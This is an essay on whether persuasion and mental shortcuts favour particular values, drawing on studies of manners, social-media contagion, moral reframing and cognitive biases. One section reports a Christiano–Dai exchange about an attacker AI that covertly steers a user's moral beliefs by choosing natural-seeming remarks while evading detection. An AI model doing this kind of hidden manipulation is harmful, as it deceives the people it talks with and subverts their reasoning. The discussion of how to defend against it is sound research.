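Suppose that 100 people care about both safety and freedom, and give their time to whichever seems to be under more threat. Half of them work for order and half for liberty. Ten of the liberty group are there only because they overestimate police abuse. If everyone learns the truth, those ten switch sides and order has 60. But suppose that burglary is also much rarer than people think, and that 20 of the original order group are there only because they fear it. Those 20 then switch to liberty, and order ends with 40. Learning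 the truth therefore helps order or liberty depending on how common burglary really is. It changes how people divide their effort between the two aims, even though they still care about both as they did before.

If someone admires obedience for its own sake, though, crime statistics don't bear on that admiration. A truth-favouring process can weaken this value only indirectly, by drawing people's effort to rival values. So when a value loses support in an honest discussion, we can't conclude that it is false. Its supporters may have relied on a factual mistake, or they may just have had fewer useful facts to offer.

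Lukas Finnveden uses "asymmetric persuasion" for something close to Alexander's idea. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), it means the difference between how well an AI can persuade people of true things and how well it can persuade them of anything. Christiano's sense of the term, in which people are more easily persuaded of some values than of others, is independent of this. A persuader might be equally good at convincing people of truths and falsehoods and still find it easier to persuade frightened people to value order than liberty. Experiments that compare persuasion towards true and false claims therefore measure Finnveden's asymmetry, and are evidence about Christiano's only if the truth supports one value more than another. Finnveden also points out that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether what you persuaded them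 of is true, which is a reason to expect AI systems to get better at persuasion in general before they get better at persuading people of the truth.

The style of a message is a poor guide to whether it favours truth. The philosopher Robin McKenna gives the example of a film that shows factory farming with almost no narration (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, 2025). The film states no argument, but it can give viewers reasons to think the practice wrong. A viewer whose attitude changes because of what the farms are like has responded rationally. A historian, meanwhile, can write in a sober tone but select only the facts that support a favourite cause. One test is whether the message would work as well if the facts were different. A documentary on factory farms would lose much of its force if the farms were pleasant, unless the film-makers staged the footage. A film with an actor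 playing a burglar would work equally well in a town with no burglaries.

*Asymmetric institution*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that people's beliefs don't always become more accurate as they spend more time thinking about a topic. A little reasoning can lead someone to abandon a sensible custom whose purpose they haven't discovered, and only much more reasoning would bring them back to it. A weekend of balanced discussion might end after they have rejected the custom but before they have reasoned enough to return to it.

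### What changes if there is no moral truth

Suppose that fear makes the supporters of both movements care less about foreigners, at the same rate. Neither movement gains on the other. If the change goes far enough, nobody with the old attitude will be left to object. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can still say that everyone has moved away from the truth.

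Realism makes such a judgement possible but doesn't tell us how to reach it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against using today's values to judge the past, because whatever processes produced those values also produced the people who now approve of them. They use the fall in family size over the last two hundred years to show how much the judgement depends on the moral view. Many people see the fall as progress, but under total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, it has arguably been an enormous loss. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive.

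An anti-realist thinks there are no such independent moral facts, so they need another standard. On the simplest form of subjectivism, an outcome is better if you prefer it. But then people whose concern for foreigners is about to fade will condemn the change now and approve of it afterwards. A subjectivist can avoid this by appealing to what people would prefer after some idealising process, such as correcting their factual mistakes and removing contradictions. These idealised preferences can then count against a change that people have actually come to like.

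MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that no such process is privileged. An objectively correct process would fit poorly with subjectivism, whose appeal comes from suspicion of objective correctness in ethics. Someone who rejects the supposedly correct process can ask why they should follow it instead of the one they prefer. But if each person's own preferences determine the process, too many choices remain open, such as how much intuitions should count against simplicity, which contradictions should give way, and how far the result may stray from where the person began.

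They add that people who agreed on all this could still differ over what to value. Two classical utilitarians would need to settle what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Present agreement is little comfort, on their view, because people have done so little reflecting. Two people who set out from the same spot must be close together after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

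One possible reply is that some standards apply to anyone who has preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will have trouble choosing among them, whatever they value. This would give a few rules special standing without relying on moral facts. But the reply establishes little, because such rules require only that the person give up at least one of these preferences, not any particular one.

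A stronger reply is that a baseline doesn't require everyone to converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether humanity will agree on a very narrow target, and for that purpose small differences matter a lot. To judge the films, we only need to know whether they moved opinion towards or away from what people would endorse on reflection. Suppose reasonable ways of reflecting would leave order with anything from 40% to 48%. The films moved it from 50% to 54%, which is further from the result of every one of them. If the range were 40% to 60%, there would be no answer on this baseline. Reasonable ways of reflecting will probably agree on the direction when the issue is a plain factual mistake, since nearly all of them include correcting such mistakes, but they may well disagree when the issue is how much liberty is worth.

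We could also let each person supply their own procedure for reflection and add up the results, which gives a baseline even if no two people reflect alike. But a manipulator can change the procedure too. A campaign that taught people to trust their gut would change what they count as good reflection, and the idealised versions of those people would then approve of the campaign. Using the procedure they had beforehand avoids this, but discards anything they have since learned about how to think. The argument that no procedure is privileged therefore rules out a complete standard, but leaves a partial one that works best where the mistakes are factual.

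### Telling manipulation from deliberation

Christiano and Wei Dai met the same difficulty as a practical problem in an online exchange about whether an AI assistant could protect its user from manipulative messages. Dai imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano, perhaps for years, until he believes some moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The AI must also avoid looking like an attacker. The difficulty is how Christiano's own AI would tell this from an ordinary conversation about right and wrong.

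Christiano eventually answered with a simple model. Let X be the judgement Paul would reach after ideal deliberation. The AI cares about X but can't observe it. It observes X′, the judgement Paul actually reaches through imperfect deliberation, and uses it to form X″, its best estimate of X. An attacker sends Paul a message, M, to distort X′ and thereby X″. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent M, then M can't push X″ in any direction the attacker could predict, because a best estimate already accounts for everything predictable. If M shifts X′ predictably, the AI knows that X′ has become less informative about X.

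As an invented example, suppose Paul is judging how much weight order deserves, from 0 to 100. The AI starts with a guess of 50 and has learned to move halfway towards whatever Paul concludes. Without the attacker's message, Paul would conclude 60, and the AI would settle on 55. The message raises people's answers by 10 on average, though the amount varies a lot from person to person, and Paul says 70. The AI subtracts 10 but, because the result is less reliable, moves only a quarter of the way from 50 to 60 and settles on 52.5. If Paul would have said 40 without the message and says 50 after it, the AI settles on 47.5 instead of 45. Over many such users, the message doesn't raise the AI's estimates on average, so the attacker gains nothing. A defence like this can therefore prevent a push towards order, but the AI learns less from users, which favours whatever it assumed at the start.

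Christiano listed several ways in which reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined the ideal process that yields X. An AI that defers to Paul isn't treating his opinion as evidence. The attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. It is also unclear whether a defender can keep up with an attacker, though Christiano thought this likely if the two are equally sophisticated.

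Before Christiano set out this model, Dai had explained that the attack could lead Paul to a philosophical error without involving any falsehood that he or his AI could recognise. Nobody yet knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy. The AI can correct a false claim about burglary figures by looking them up, but it has nothing to look up if Paul's mistake is in how he weighs liberty against safety.

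Christiano then described how such an attack on his model could work. The attacker generates several remarks that a person might naturally make, and each time sends the one that pushes Paul furthest towards the chosen conclusion. Any single remark could have come from a sincere friend, but the errors compound over a long series. The defender can see which way each remark pushes, but can't easily tell whether the whole conversation leans that way because someone selected the remarks or because honest reasoning leads there. Researchers face the same problem with the cosmopolitan shift in Deliberative Polls, where they can see the direction of the shift but not its cause. Christiano thought the defender would notice after a few instances that the errors kept pushing in the same direction, and that the problem should arise only where the answer depends on things that other people know but Paul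 and his AI don't.

But to notice errors, the defender must already have a way to recognise them, and Dai doubts we have one in ethics. A defender could instead compare each speaker with a model of what that person would say if nobody had tampered with them. Dai had considered this earlier in the exchange and seen a drawback, since people also change their minds in unexpected ways for good reasons. If Dai reached a surprising moral conclusion and wanted to discuss it, Christiano's AI might treat the message as a sign of tampering and become more likely to block him. Moral progress would then depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think. If the filters were wrong from the start, people might be unable to work together to correct them, because any proposal to change the filters could look like an attack.

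## Whether some values are easier to instil than others

Maximising the complexity of the universe, Christiano's example of an aim that might win converts easily, fits into one short sentence. Someone with ordinary values would need many more, because they care about their family, fairness, beauty and much else, and would have to explain which matters most in which circumstances. If people find simple aims more attractive than they would after careful thought, recruiters for complexity have an advantage. The argument that weaknesses favour some values in this way has three premises:

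1. Values differ in some feature, such as how simple they are, how much emotion they arouse, or how easily someone can check whether an action serves them.
2. An exploitable weakness makes values with that feature easier to spread.
3. People who hold other values can't cheaply give those values the feature.

If all three are true, exploiting the weakness favours the values that have the feature, unless differences between targets or persuaders cancel the advantage.

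Values clearly differ in these ways, but a value can have one of the features without the others. Maximising complexity is a simple value, but few people feel strongly about it, and it is hard to check because complexity can be measured in many ways. Loyalty to one's family arouses strong feelings, but nobody could list everything it requires. We can therefore learn little about simple values from evidence that emotional ones spread well.

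The same features can also help a value without any manipulation. In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, Finnveden says that people can coordinate more easily around simpler goals, and can more easily build institutions and AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to check. For example, a charity can check its staff's work more easily if they hand out mosquito nets than if they promote wisdom, because it can count the nets. The mosquito-net charity may grow faster even though nobody has fooled its donors, so the success of a simple value isn't in itself a sign that someone has exploited a weakness.

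As an extreme case, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that some ideas might be so potent that merely considering one makes a person highly likely to adopt it, and might also discourage them from changing their mind later. They say this about mistaken non-moral views, but it could apply to values too. Suppose that everyone listens to one randomly chosen person per period, and that anyone who hears the idea adopts it for good. An idea that starts with one person in a million would then spread to a majority in twenty periods.

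No known value spreads like that among people who are free to reject it. More generally, people have been preaching to, flattering and frightening one another for thousands of years, so the values that spread most easily by those methods should already be common. This is some reason to doubt that a familiar weakness will produce large new shifts in values. The argument applies less to new methods of persuasion, which could favour different values and work faster than people learn to resist them.

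### Disgust and the survival of manners

Some of the best evidence that emotion helps norms last comes from the history of table manners. Nichols (2002), in *On the Genealogy of Norms*, argues that we will probably never know how most norms began, because there are too many plausible stories and too few records. It is easier to study which norms survived. Nichols expects norms to survive better if they forbid something people already find upsetting.

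One reason is memory. In a 1963 experiment that Nichols describes, Kleinsmith and Kaplan found that people remembered emotionally charged words worse than neutral ones after two minutes, but better after a week. Passing on a custom depends on long-term memory. Another reason is that disgust makes a breach of manners seem more serious. In Nichols's own experiments, people condemned a dinner guest who spat into a glass of water before drinking it much more strongly than one who drank tomato soup from the bowl. They were also more likely to say the spitting would be wrong even if the host had allowed it.

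Nichols tested the prediction on Erasmus's *On Good Manners for Boys*, an etiquette book of 1530 that went through 130 editions. He took the rules about bodily functions and the rules around them. One coder marked the acts likely to cause disgust at things like bodily fluids, and two others judged whether each rule fits present-day manners. None of the three knew the study's purpose or where the rules came from. Nichols then excluded four rules that permitted something disgusting, such as catching spittle in a cloth, which left 57 rules.

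| Rule in Erasmus | Still part of manners | No longer part of manners | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids a disgusting act | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| Concerns anything else | 12 | 32 | 27% |

If the rules were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand tries. They aren't fully independent, since several rules about the nose may survive or disappear together, but luck is still a poor explanation. Hygiene is a better one, because many disgusting acts also spread disease and people may have kept the rules against them because they were useful. The other rules may also have disappeared for reasons unrelated to emotion. In *The Decline in Shared Collective Conscience*, Abrutyn and Carter used American etiquette manuals to test Émile Durkheim's theory that norms become more general and abstract as societies become more complex, and they interpreted a change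 in the manuals' language as support for it. Such a trend would remove many detailed instructions about posture and tableware, whether or not anyone found them dull.

The sociologist Norbert Elias, whose history of manners drew Nichols to Erasmus, thought the influence ran largely the other way, with social pressure teaching people what to find disgusting. Erasmus told boys to tread on anything purulent they had spat on the ground. By 1672 a French writer called it indecent to spit on the ground in front of people of rank, even if one put a foot on it, and a nineteenth-century English manual told readers never to spit. If Elias is right, a norm can acquire emotional force it did not have at first. Nichols replies that people are at least predisposed to find saliva and mucus disgusting, which is why he limited the test to such things. Erasmus also wanted the cup to the right of the plate,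 and a campaign is unlikely to make people disgusted by a cup on the left.

Manners are very different from ultimate aims, but Nichols extends the argument to the moral rule against harming others, on the grounds that other people's distress upsets almost everyone from infancy. If so, emotion has helped compassion to spread. But its effect is limited, because Nichols also recounts a sixteenth-century description of the Aztecs, who presumably had the same emotional capacities as everyone else, torturing and killing captives at public celebrations.

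It is also doubtful that compassion spreads through an exploitable weakness. Someone who learned that sympathy sustains the ban on torture would probably be glad that it does. The premise requires an emotional effect that people would reject once they understood it. An example is a politician calling a minority dirty so that voters will feel disgust at the thought of living near them. Nichols's result makes it plausible that such a message would last, but does not test whether it would.

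Nichols also predicts that when stories are passed on by word of mouth, their emotional parts survive better than the rest. A transmission-chain experiment, in which each person retells a story to the next, could test whether this favours particular values. If the story contained a frightening reason to value order and an equally frightening reason to value liberty, the researchers could count how often each reason reached the end of the chain. Finding that bad news outlasts good news would not show that either value has an advantage, because both movements have bad news to tell. Most of the memory experiments that Nichols relies on used negative material, so they have the same limitation.

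### Moral emotion on social media

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted the words in each tweet that appeared in a dictionary of moral terms, a dictionary of emotional terms, or both, as "hate" does. Each additional word that appeared in both was associated with about 20% more retweets, after the researchers controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers. Purely moral words made no clear difference on two of the three topics.

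If negative emotion always spread best, movements with something to warn about would have an edge over movements with something to celebrate. Brady and colleagues found no such rule:

| Topic | Change in retweets per positive moral-emotional word | Change per negative moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | +9% (borderline) | +19% |
| Same-sex marriage | +92% | −13% |
| Climate change | +3% (not significant) | +31% |

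Most tweets about same-sex marriage at the time were celebrating it, which may be why those with hostile words were retweeted less. Words of disgust had no significant effect on retweets for any topic, although disgust seems to have preserved Erasmus's rules. Sad words were associated with fewer retweets on all three topics.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that the effect was real. They got the same results as Brady and colleagues from the original data, but when they applied the method to six other sets of tweets, moral-emotional words went with more sharing in only two. One of those results, for tweets about COVID-19, disappeared when they added the original study's controls. They then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. A higher count went with more sharing in four of the six sets, and in five the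 letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. People don't share tweets because of these letters, but huge collections of tweets contain many such accidental patterns, and researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing which tweets to exclude and what to control for.

Later work has mostly supported the original finding, with a smaller effect. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the study on 849,266 messages using an analysis plan registered in advance, and found a 15% increase in sharing per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found a 12% increase (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). Registering the plan reduces the concern about flexible analysis, but it doesn't show that the words cause the sharing. Experiments by Brady and Van Bavel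 (2025) provide some evidence that they do, because moral-emotional wording affected whether people intended to share a message.

The results also depend on how researchers measure moral content. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of a dictionary to judge nine of the earlier sets of tweets. Tweets with moral content were shared more in seven of the nine sets. In the tweets about the #MeToo movement, moral content was associated with 9% less sharing when measured with the dictionary, but 92% more when measured with the language model. These figures aren't comparable with Brady's 20%, because they are for moral content with emotional wording held constant. The model agreed with human coders on whether a tweet had moral content only 72% of the time.

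Moral emotion probably helps messages spread. But anyone can add words like "hate" or "love" to a message, so this favours particular values only if it helps some values more than others. There are a few signs that it does. In the 2017 study, moral-emotional language gave tweets about climate change an extra boost among people who shared the author's politics, and this boost was larger for conservatives than for liberals. The differences on the other two topics were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

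Outrage may also be more useful to a movement that wants to punish wrongdoers than to one that wants to reform institutions. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, Li, Wang and Cao (2025) analysed 189,872 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Where the public could blame an individual, such as a police officer who kicked a student, each additional moral-emotional word per hundred characters was associated with 34% more reposts. The increase was only 4% in disputes about the rules of the education system. In posts about gender-based violence, each additional word was associated with 16% fewer reposts, although moral-emotional words that expressed fear were still associated with more. But Li and colleagues point out that Chinese moderators are more likely to restrain criticism of the system, so the difference may come from censorship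 more than from readers.

People can also share a message widely without converting anyone. In the 2017 study, moral-emotional language increased retweets more among people on the author's own side than among opponents, at least for gun control and climate change. If supporters of order mostly pass their angriest messages to one another, they win few new supporters. They may even lose some, since Brady and Van Bavel found that people who share such messages seem less open-minded, and less worth talking to, across party lines. Rathje and Van Bavel note in *Psychology of virality* that widely shared content is often not widely liked.

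### Weaknesses as general-purpose levers

On the opposing view, a persuader can use the same weakness to move people in any direction. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) demonstrate this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to predict how people choose in simple games, then trained a second system, by trial and error against the first, to steer those choices towards a target. They then tested the second system on real people.

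In one game, players chose repeatedly between two options. The system had to give both options the same number of rewards overall, but it could time the rewards so that players came to prefer the option the researchers had picked. Another game tested whether players could hold back a response, and a third was about trusting a partner with money. The system managed to steer players in all three games. In the trust game, the researchers trained one version of the system to keep as much money as possible and another to even out the earnings, so they used the same technique for greed and for equality.

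This shows that some weaknesses do not inherently favour one option over another. But the players had no reason to care which option they came to prefer, and nobody tried to change what they valued. A technique that moves people equally well towards either of two meaningless buttons might still move them more easily towards order than towards liberty.

Research on moral reframing, which means arguing for a cause from its opponents' moral values instead of one's own, comes closer to real disputes. Stanford News (2015) reports that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this on American liberals and conservatives. Conservatives found the case for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans than when it appealed to fairness and equality. Liberals responded better to arguments for high military spending and for making English the official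 language when these drew on liberal values. Matching the audience's values helped in every case. Another study, *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates*, used the method to weaken liberals' and conservatives' support for their own side's candidate in the 2016 presidential election.

Both sides can therefore use the technique, which counts against the third premise. A movement whose cause lacks emotional appeal for some audience can link it to something that audience already cares about. This may not be easy, though. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked people to write arguments that would persuade the other side, and offered a chance of a $50 bonus for effective ones. Fewer than a tenth of the arguments appealed to the other side's morality, and about a third of the liberals attacked it. Feinberg and Willer attribute this to the advocates'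 own convictions.

That obstacle may not last. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) assessed how well people could reframe arguments after using an educational programme about ethical disagreement. A hired copywriter with no opinion on the issue would not have the problem at all. If the more sincere movement refuses to hire one, its disadvantage comes from its scruples about persuasion and has little to do with how easy its values are to spread.

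There is also some doubt about why reframing works. *The Argument and Some Objections*, from an online course in moral psychology, objects to the theory behind reframing and to the evidence that moral psychology varies between cultures. It treats reframing's apparent success as a puzzle. Perhaps the audience is responding to something else, such as surprise at hearing an opponent speak respectfully about patriotism.

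More importantly, reframing changes people's views on a policy but not their values. A conservative who comes to support same-sex marriage out of patriotism has not come to care more about equality. That support is enough for campaigners who only want to change the law, but those who want people to care more about equality have gained only a vote on one issue, and have reminded a conservative how much patriotism matters. This looks like the problem Christiano raised, since the more persuasive message spreads values other than the campaigners' own.

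### When people adopt the slogan instead of the value

The dispute therefore depends on what it means for a value to acquire a feature. Moral-emotional words are a feature of the message, and any movement can add them. The disgust that protects the rule against spitting in a glass comes from the act the rule forbids, so a rule about cups can't acquire it. Both messages and values can be simple. A movement with a complicated value can write a simple slogan, but its recruits may then believe the slogan rather than the original value.

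Suppose the liberty movement holds that the state may restrict people only to prevent serious harm to others, and only if nothing milder would work. Its film reduces this to "Hands off!" The order movement wants the state to protect people from danger, and its film ends with "Keep us safe!", which is nearly the whole of its view. Each movement spends 6,000 showing its film to 1,000 undecided people and wins 60 supporters, so a poll would show a tie.

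Now a deadly infection breaks out, and the government proposes a short quarantine because nothing milder would stop it. The liberty principle permits this, but "Hands off!" doesn't. Of the 60 liberty recruits, 20 accept the quarantine for the reason the principle gives, and 40 reject it because they think the state should never tell anyone what to do. Of the 60 order recruits, 54 accept it for the reason the order movement would give. So order has gained 54 people who share its value, while liberty has gained only 20, plus 40 who hold a cruder view that neither movement set out to promote.

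The liberty movement could try to teach those 40 its actual principle. Suppose that evening classes cost 50 per person and half of the 40 come to accept it. The movement has then spent 8,000 in total and has 40 real adherents, at 200 each, compared with 300 each without the classes and about 111 each for the order movement. So the subtle value can be spread, but it costs more, and the size of order's advantage depends on the cost of teaching. If an hour of free conversation were enough to explain the principle to everyone, there would be almost no difference.

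Frightening films may make the teaching harder. In one memory study that Nichols reviews, people watched a teacher and a student argue. Some saw the argument become heated, while others saw it stay civil. Both groups remembered the main events well, but those who saw the heated version remembered fewer minor details. The exceptions to a principle aren't quite like the background details of a film, but if fear has a similar effect on them, a frightening film will leave people with "Hands off!" and without the part about serious harm. Movements might then have to choose between a message that spreads and one that conveys what they believe.

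A defender of the general-purpose view can reply that the 40 are still useful. They vote for the liberty movement and give it money, and leaders who do understand the principle decide how to spend it. The principle can gain influence from people who have never grasped it, just as most religions have had far more worshippers than theologians. This is a good reply as long as the leaders stay in charge. If the movement lets its new members vote on the quarantine, they will reject it by 40 votes to 20, and they may go on to replace the leaders with people who think as they do.

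How much this matters depends on how often the slogan and the value lead to different choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with very different views agree on the value of goods such as health. People who think only pleasure matters and people who think satisfying preferences matters both want to cure diseases, so a campaign for "health for all" serves both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to break down once people have most of these widely useful goods and the technology to pursue more specific aims. A life designed for the greatest pleasure might be a featureless bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy. A slogan could therefore promote a subtle value for decades but stop doing so when people have the most power to act on their values.

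The example made order simple and liberty subtle, but either value could be simple or subtle. Some supporters of order want safety only with fair trials and limits on police power, which would be hard to fit into a film about burglars. If simple messages win, the crude versions of both values may spread at the expense of the careful ones, while the balance between order and liberty stays the same. A survey that covered only which value people preferred would then show no effect, even though fewer people on either side would accept any limits on what they wanted.

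## Whether mental shortcuts favour particular moral views

People with different moral views pay attention to different things. A utilitarian has to count the wellbeing of everyone an action affects, including people far away or not yet born. Someone who believes in strict rules against harming looks first at what the agent does. Some of these things are easier to grasp than others: most people can picture one drowning child but not ten thousand. A mental shortcut, a quick way of judging that skips some of the relevant information, could therefore tilt opinion towards one moral view even if nobody tries to exploit it.

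### Numbers, faces, omissions and the future

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents per bird for the smallest project and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes a similar result in which people would pay no more to save all the lakes in Ontario than to save one.

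Perhaps people imagine a single oil-covered bird and name a sum that matches how they feel about it, or they may name what they consider a fair donation to a good cause. Either way, this insensitivity to scale hurts moral views on which saving 200,000 is far better than saving 2,000, and helps causes with few beneficiaries.

A related shortcut is the identifiable-victim effect, a tendency to give more to one particular person than to a larger anonymous group. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested it in 2007 with people who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 to a charity. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But in 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the comparison with about a thousand people and hypothetical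 donations, and found no effect. If the effect is real, it favours the view that we owe most to the people we meet over the view that a stranger abroad matters just as much. It also works against prevention, such as malaria control, because nobody can identify the children who would otherwise have fallen ill.

Omission bias is a preference for a harm caused by doing nothing over a smaller harm caused by acting. Iliev and colleagues describe a dilemma in which opening a dam would drive two species of fish to extinction but save twenty others downstream. Many of the people who say that no benefit could justify destroying a species would leave the dam shut. This pattern favours rules against causing harm over views that compare outcomes. People who believe in such rules needn't accept that it is a bias, because on their view causing an extinction may be worse than failing to prevent one.

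The usual evidence that people favour the present is a survey that Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney published in 1994. They asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. The median respondent treated one life now as equal to about 45 lives in a hundred years. Such a preference would hurt any view that gives future generations equal weight. But some respondents expected future technology to save those people anyway, which is a belief about the facts rather than a preference for the present. In 2003 Shane Frederick showed that the answer also depends heavily on the wording. When he asked directly whether a death from pollution next year was worse than one in a hundred years, most people called them equally bad.

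All four shortcuts work against an impartial utilitarian. For most other views, some shortcuts help and others hurt. Someone who thinks that all human beings have equal dignity and that we must never kill one to save others would gain from omission bias but lose from people's preference for familiar faces. An environmentalist loses when people ignore the distant future, but gains from omission bias when people are deciding whether to build a dam.

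### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People also tend to prefer whatever already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls this preference status quo bias when it is inappropriate. In one experiment the paper describes, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although we would expect about half to have received the gift they liked less. This might not be a mistake, since people can grow attached to a gift within minutes.

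A survey of Californian electricity customers is harder to explain in that way. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and both chose from the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Some customers may have had practical reasons, such as already owning a generator, but the gap is very large.

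Bostrom and Ord think part of the cause is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so someone who overweights the losses will reject changes that are good overall.

Their test for the bias applies when someone objects, for example, to raising human intelligence because the consequences would be bad overall. The objector is asked whether lowering it would be good. If they think this would be bad too, they are committed to the view that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it, and they should explain why. LessWrong's wiki page *reversal test* quotes the reasoning behind this demand. When a quantity can take many values, few of them will be better than the values on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

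The test also works on political questions. If a supporter of liberty opposes giving the police more power to search homes, we can ask whether the police should have less. Someone who answers yes has passed the test. Someone who wants no change in either direction might still have a good answer, for example that parliament has adjusted the rules many times and settled on those that worked. Bostrom and Ord accept that such answers are often available. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2020) argues that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose.

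Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe gene therapy would exactly offset the loss. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless someone reverses the therapy. If we wouldn't reverse it, we apparently don't think higher intelligence is bad, and our original objection to raising intelligence looks more like status quo bias.

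Status quo bias helps whichever values a society's institutions already reflect. It would have protected slavery in a country that had it, and would protect the ban on slavery a few generations after abolition. Conservatives who want to keep inherited institutions benefit almost everywhere, but someone who wants to bring back an abolished monarchy faces the same resistance as a revolutionary.

### Rules against harming and the weighing of consequences

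A much-studied claim is that quick thinking favours rules against harming, while reflection favours weighing consequences. It grew out of two imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless you hit a switch that sends it towards a single workman. Most people think hitting the switch is appropriate. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this is wrong, although again one person dies instead of five.

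Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out the explanation that the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed, known as the dual-process theory of moral judgement. The thought of pushing someone to their death sets off a fast emotional reaction against it. A slower, more flexible process compares one death with five. The two compete, and in the footbridge case the emotion usually wins.

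Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer argued that we should trust the slower process. They think that if our objection to pushing the stranger is only a reflex against close-range violence, it is weak evidence about right and wrong. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, count Greene's claim among debunking arguments, which challenge a belief by pointing to its cause. For example, if you learn that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief could still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Philosophers have made similar arguments against egoism, retribution and favouring our own species.

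If the dual-process theory is right, anything that stops people from reflecting should make them rely more on rules against harming. Greene's team tested this in 2008 by asking 82 students to judge dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed the students who approved of sacrificing one person, but not those who disapproved. But Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that it did not change how many approved.

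Other early studies did find a change in people's choices. When Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon had participants memorise a complicated pattern of dots, fewer approved of killing one person to save five. Memorising the dots made no difference when the killing would save 500.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tried the opposite approach in 2012, encouraging reflection by giving people arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants who did the puzzles first were more willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several.

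The evidence from later studies is mostly against the theory. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. Quinlan and Cohen report that about 74% of the pairs of answers favoured saving the larger number both times, and only 11% switched to it on reflection. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög and colleagues, 2016) describes two larger experiments. People under time pressure chose to save the larger number in 48.6% of dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for people who had to wait before answering. Neither this difference nor the effect of a memory task was statistically significant.

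*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The numbers in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that reflection favours weighing consequences, as the theory predicts.

| Estimate | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Only dilemmas like the footbridge case | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
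| Studies that confirmed their method had worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| All published studies, with one correction for publication bias | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| The same, with a correction that tends to overcorrect | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |

An effect of 0.06 would mean that if 50% of hurried people approve of a sacrifice, 52% or 53% of reflective people do. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so haste may matter in some settings, but there is little sign that it generally favours one moral view.

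The dilemmas are also a poor measure of moral views. When researchers showed a standard set to five professional philosophers, fewer than half of the dilemmas turned out to involve a choice between utilitarian and rule-based options. Hypothetical answers may not match what people do. In an experiment that Quinlan and Cohen discuss, 84% of participants pressed a button that they believed would divert a painful shock from five mice to one, but only 66% of those who read about the situation said they would.

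### Berker's objection

Berker argues that even if the dual-process theory were true, it wouldn't tell us which moral judgements to trust. The simplest argument against moral rules, that they come from emotion and emotion is unreliable, assumes that emotion is a worse guide to morality than calculation, which no brain scan can show. Pointing out that our emotional reactions evolved doesn't help, since our ability to calculate evolved too.

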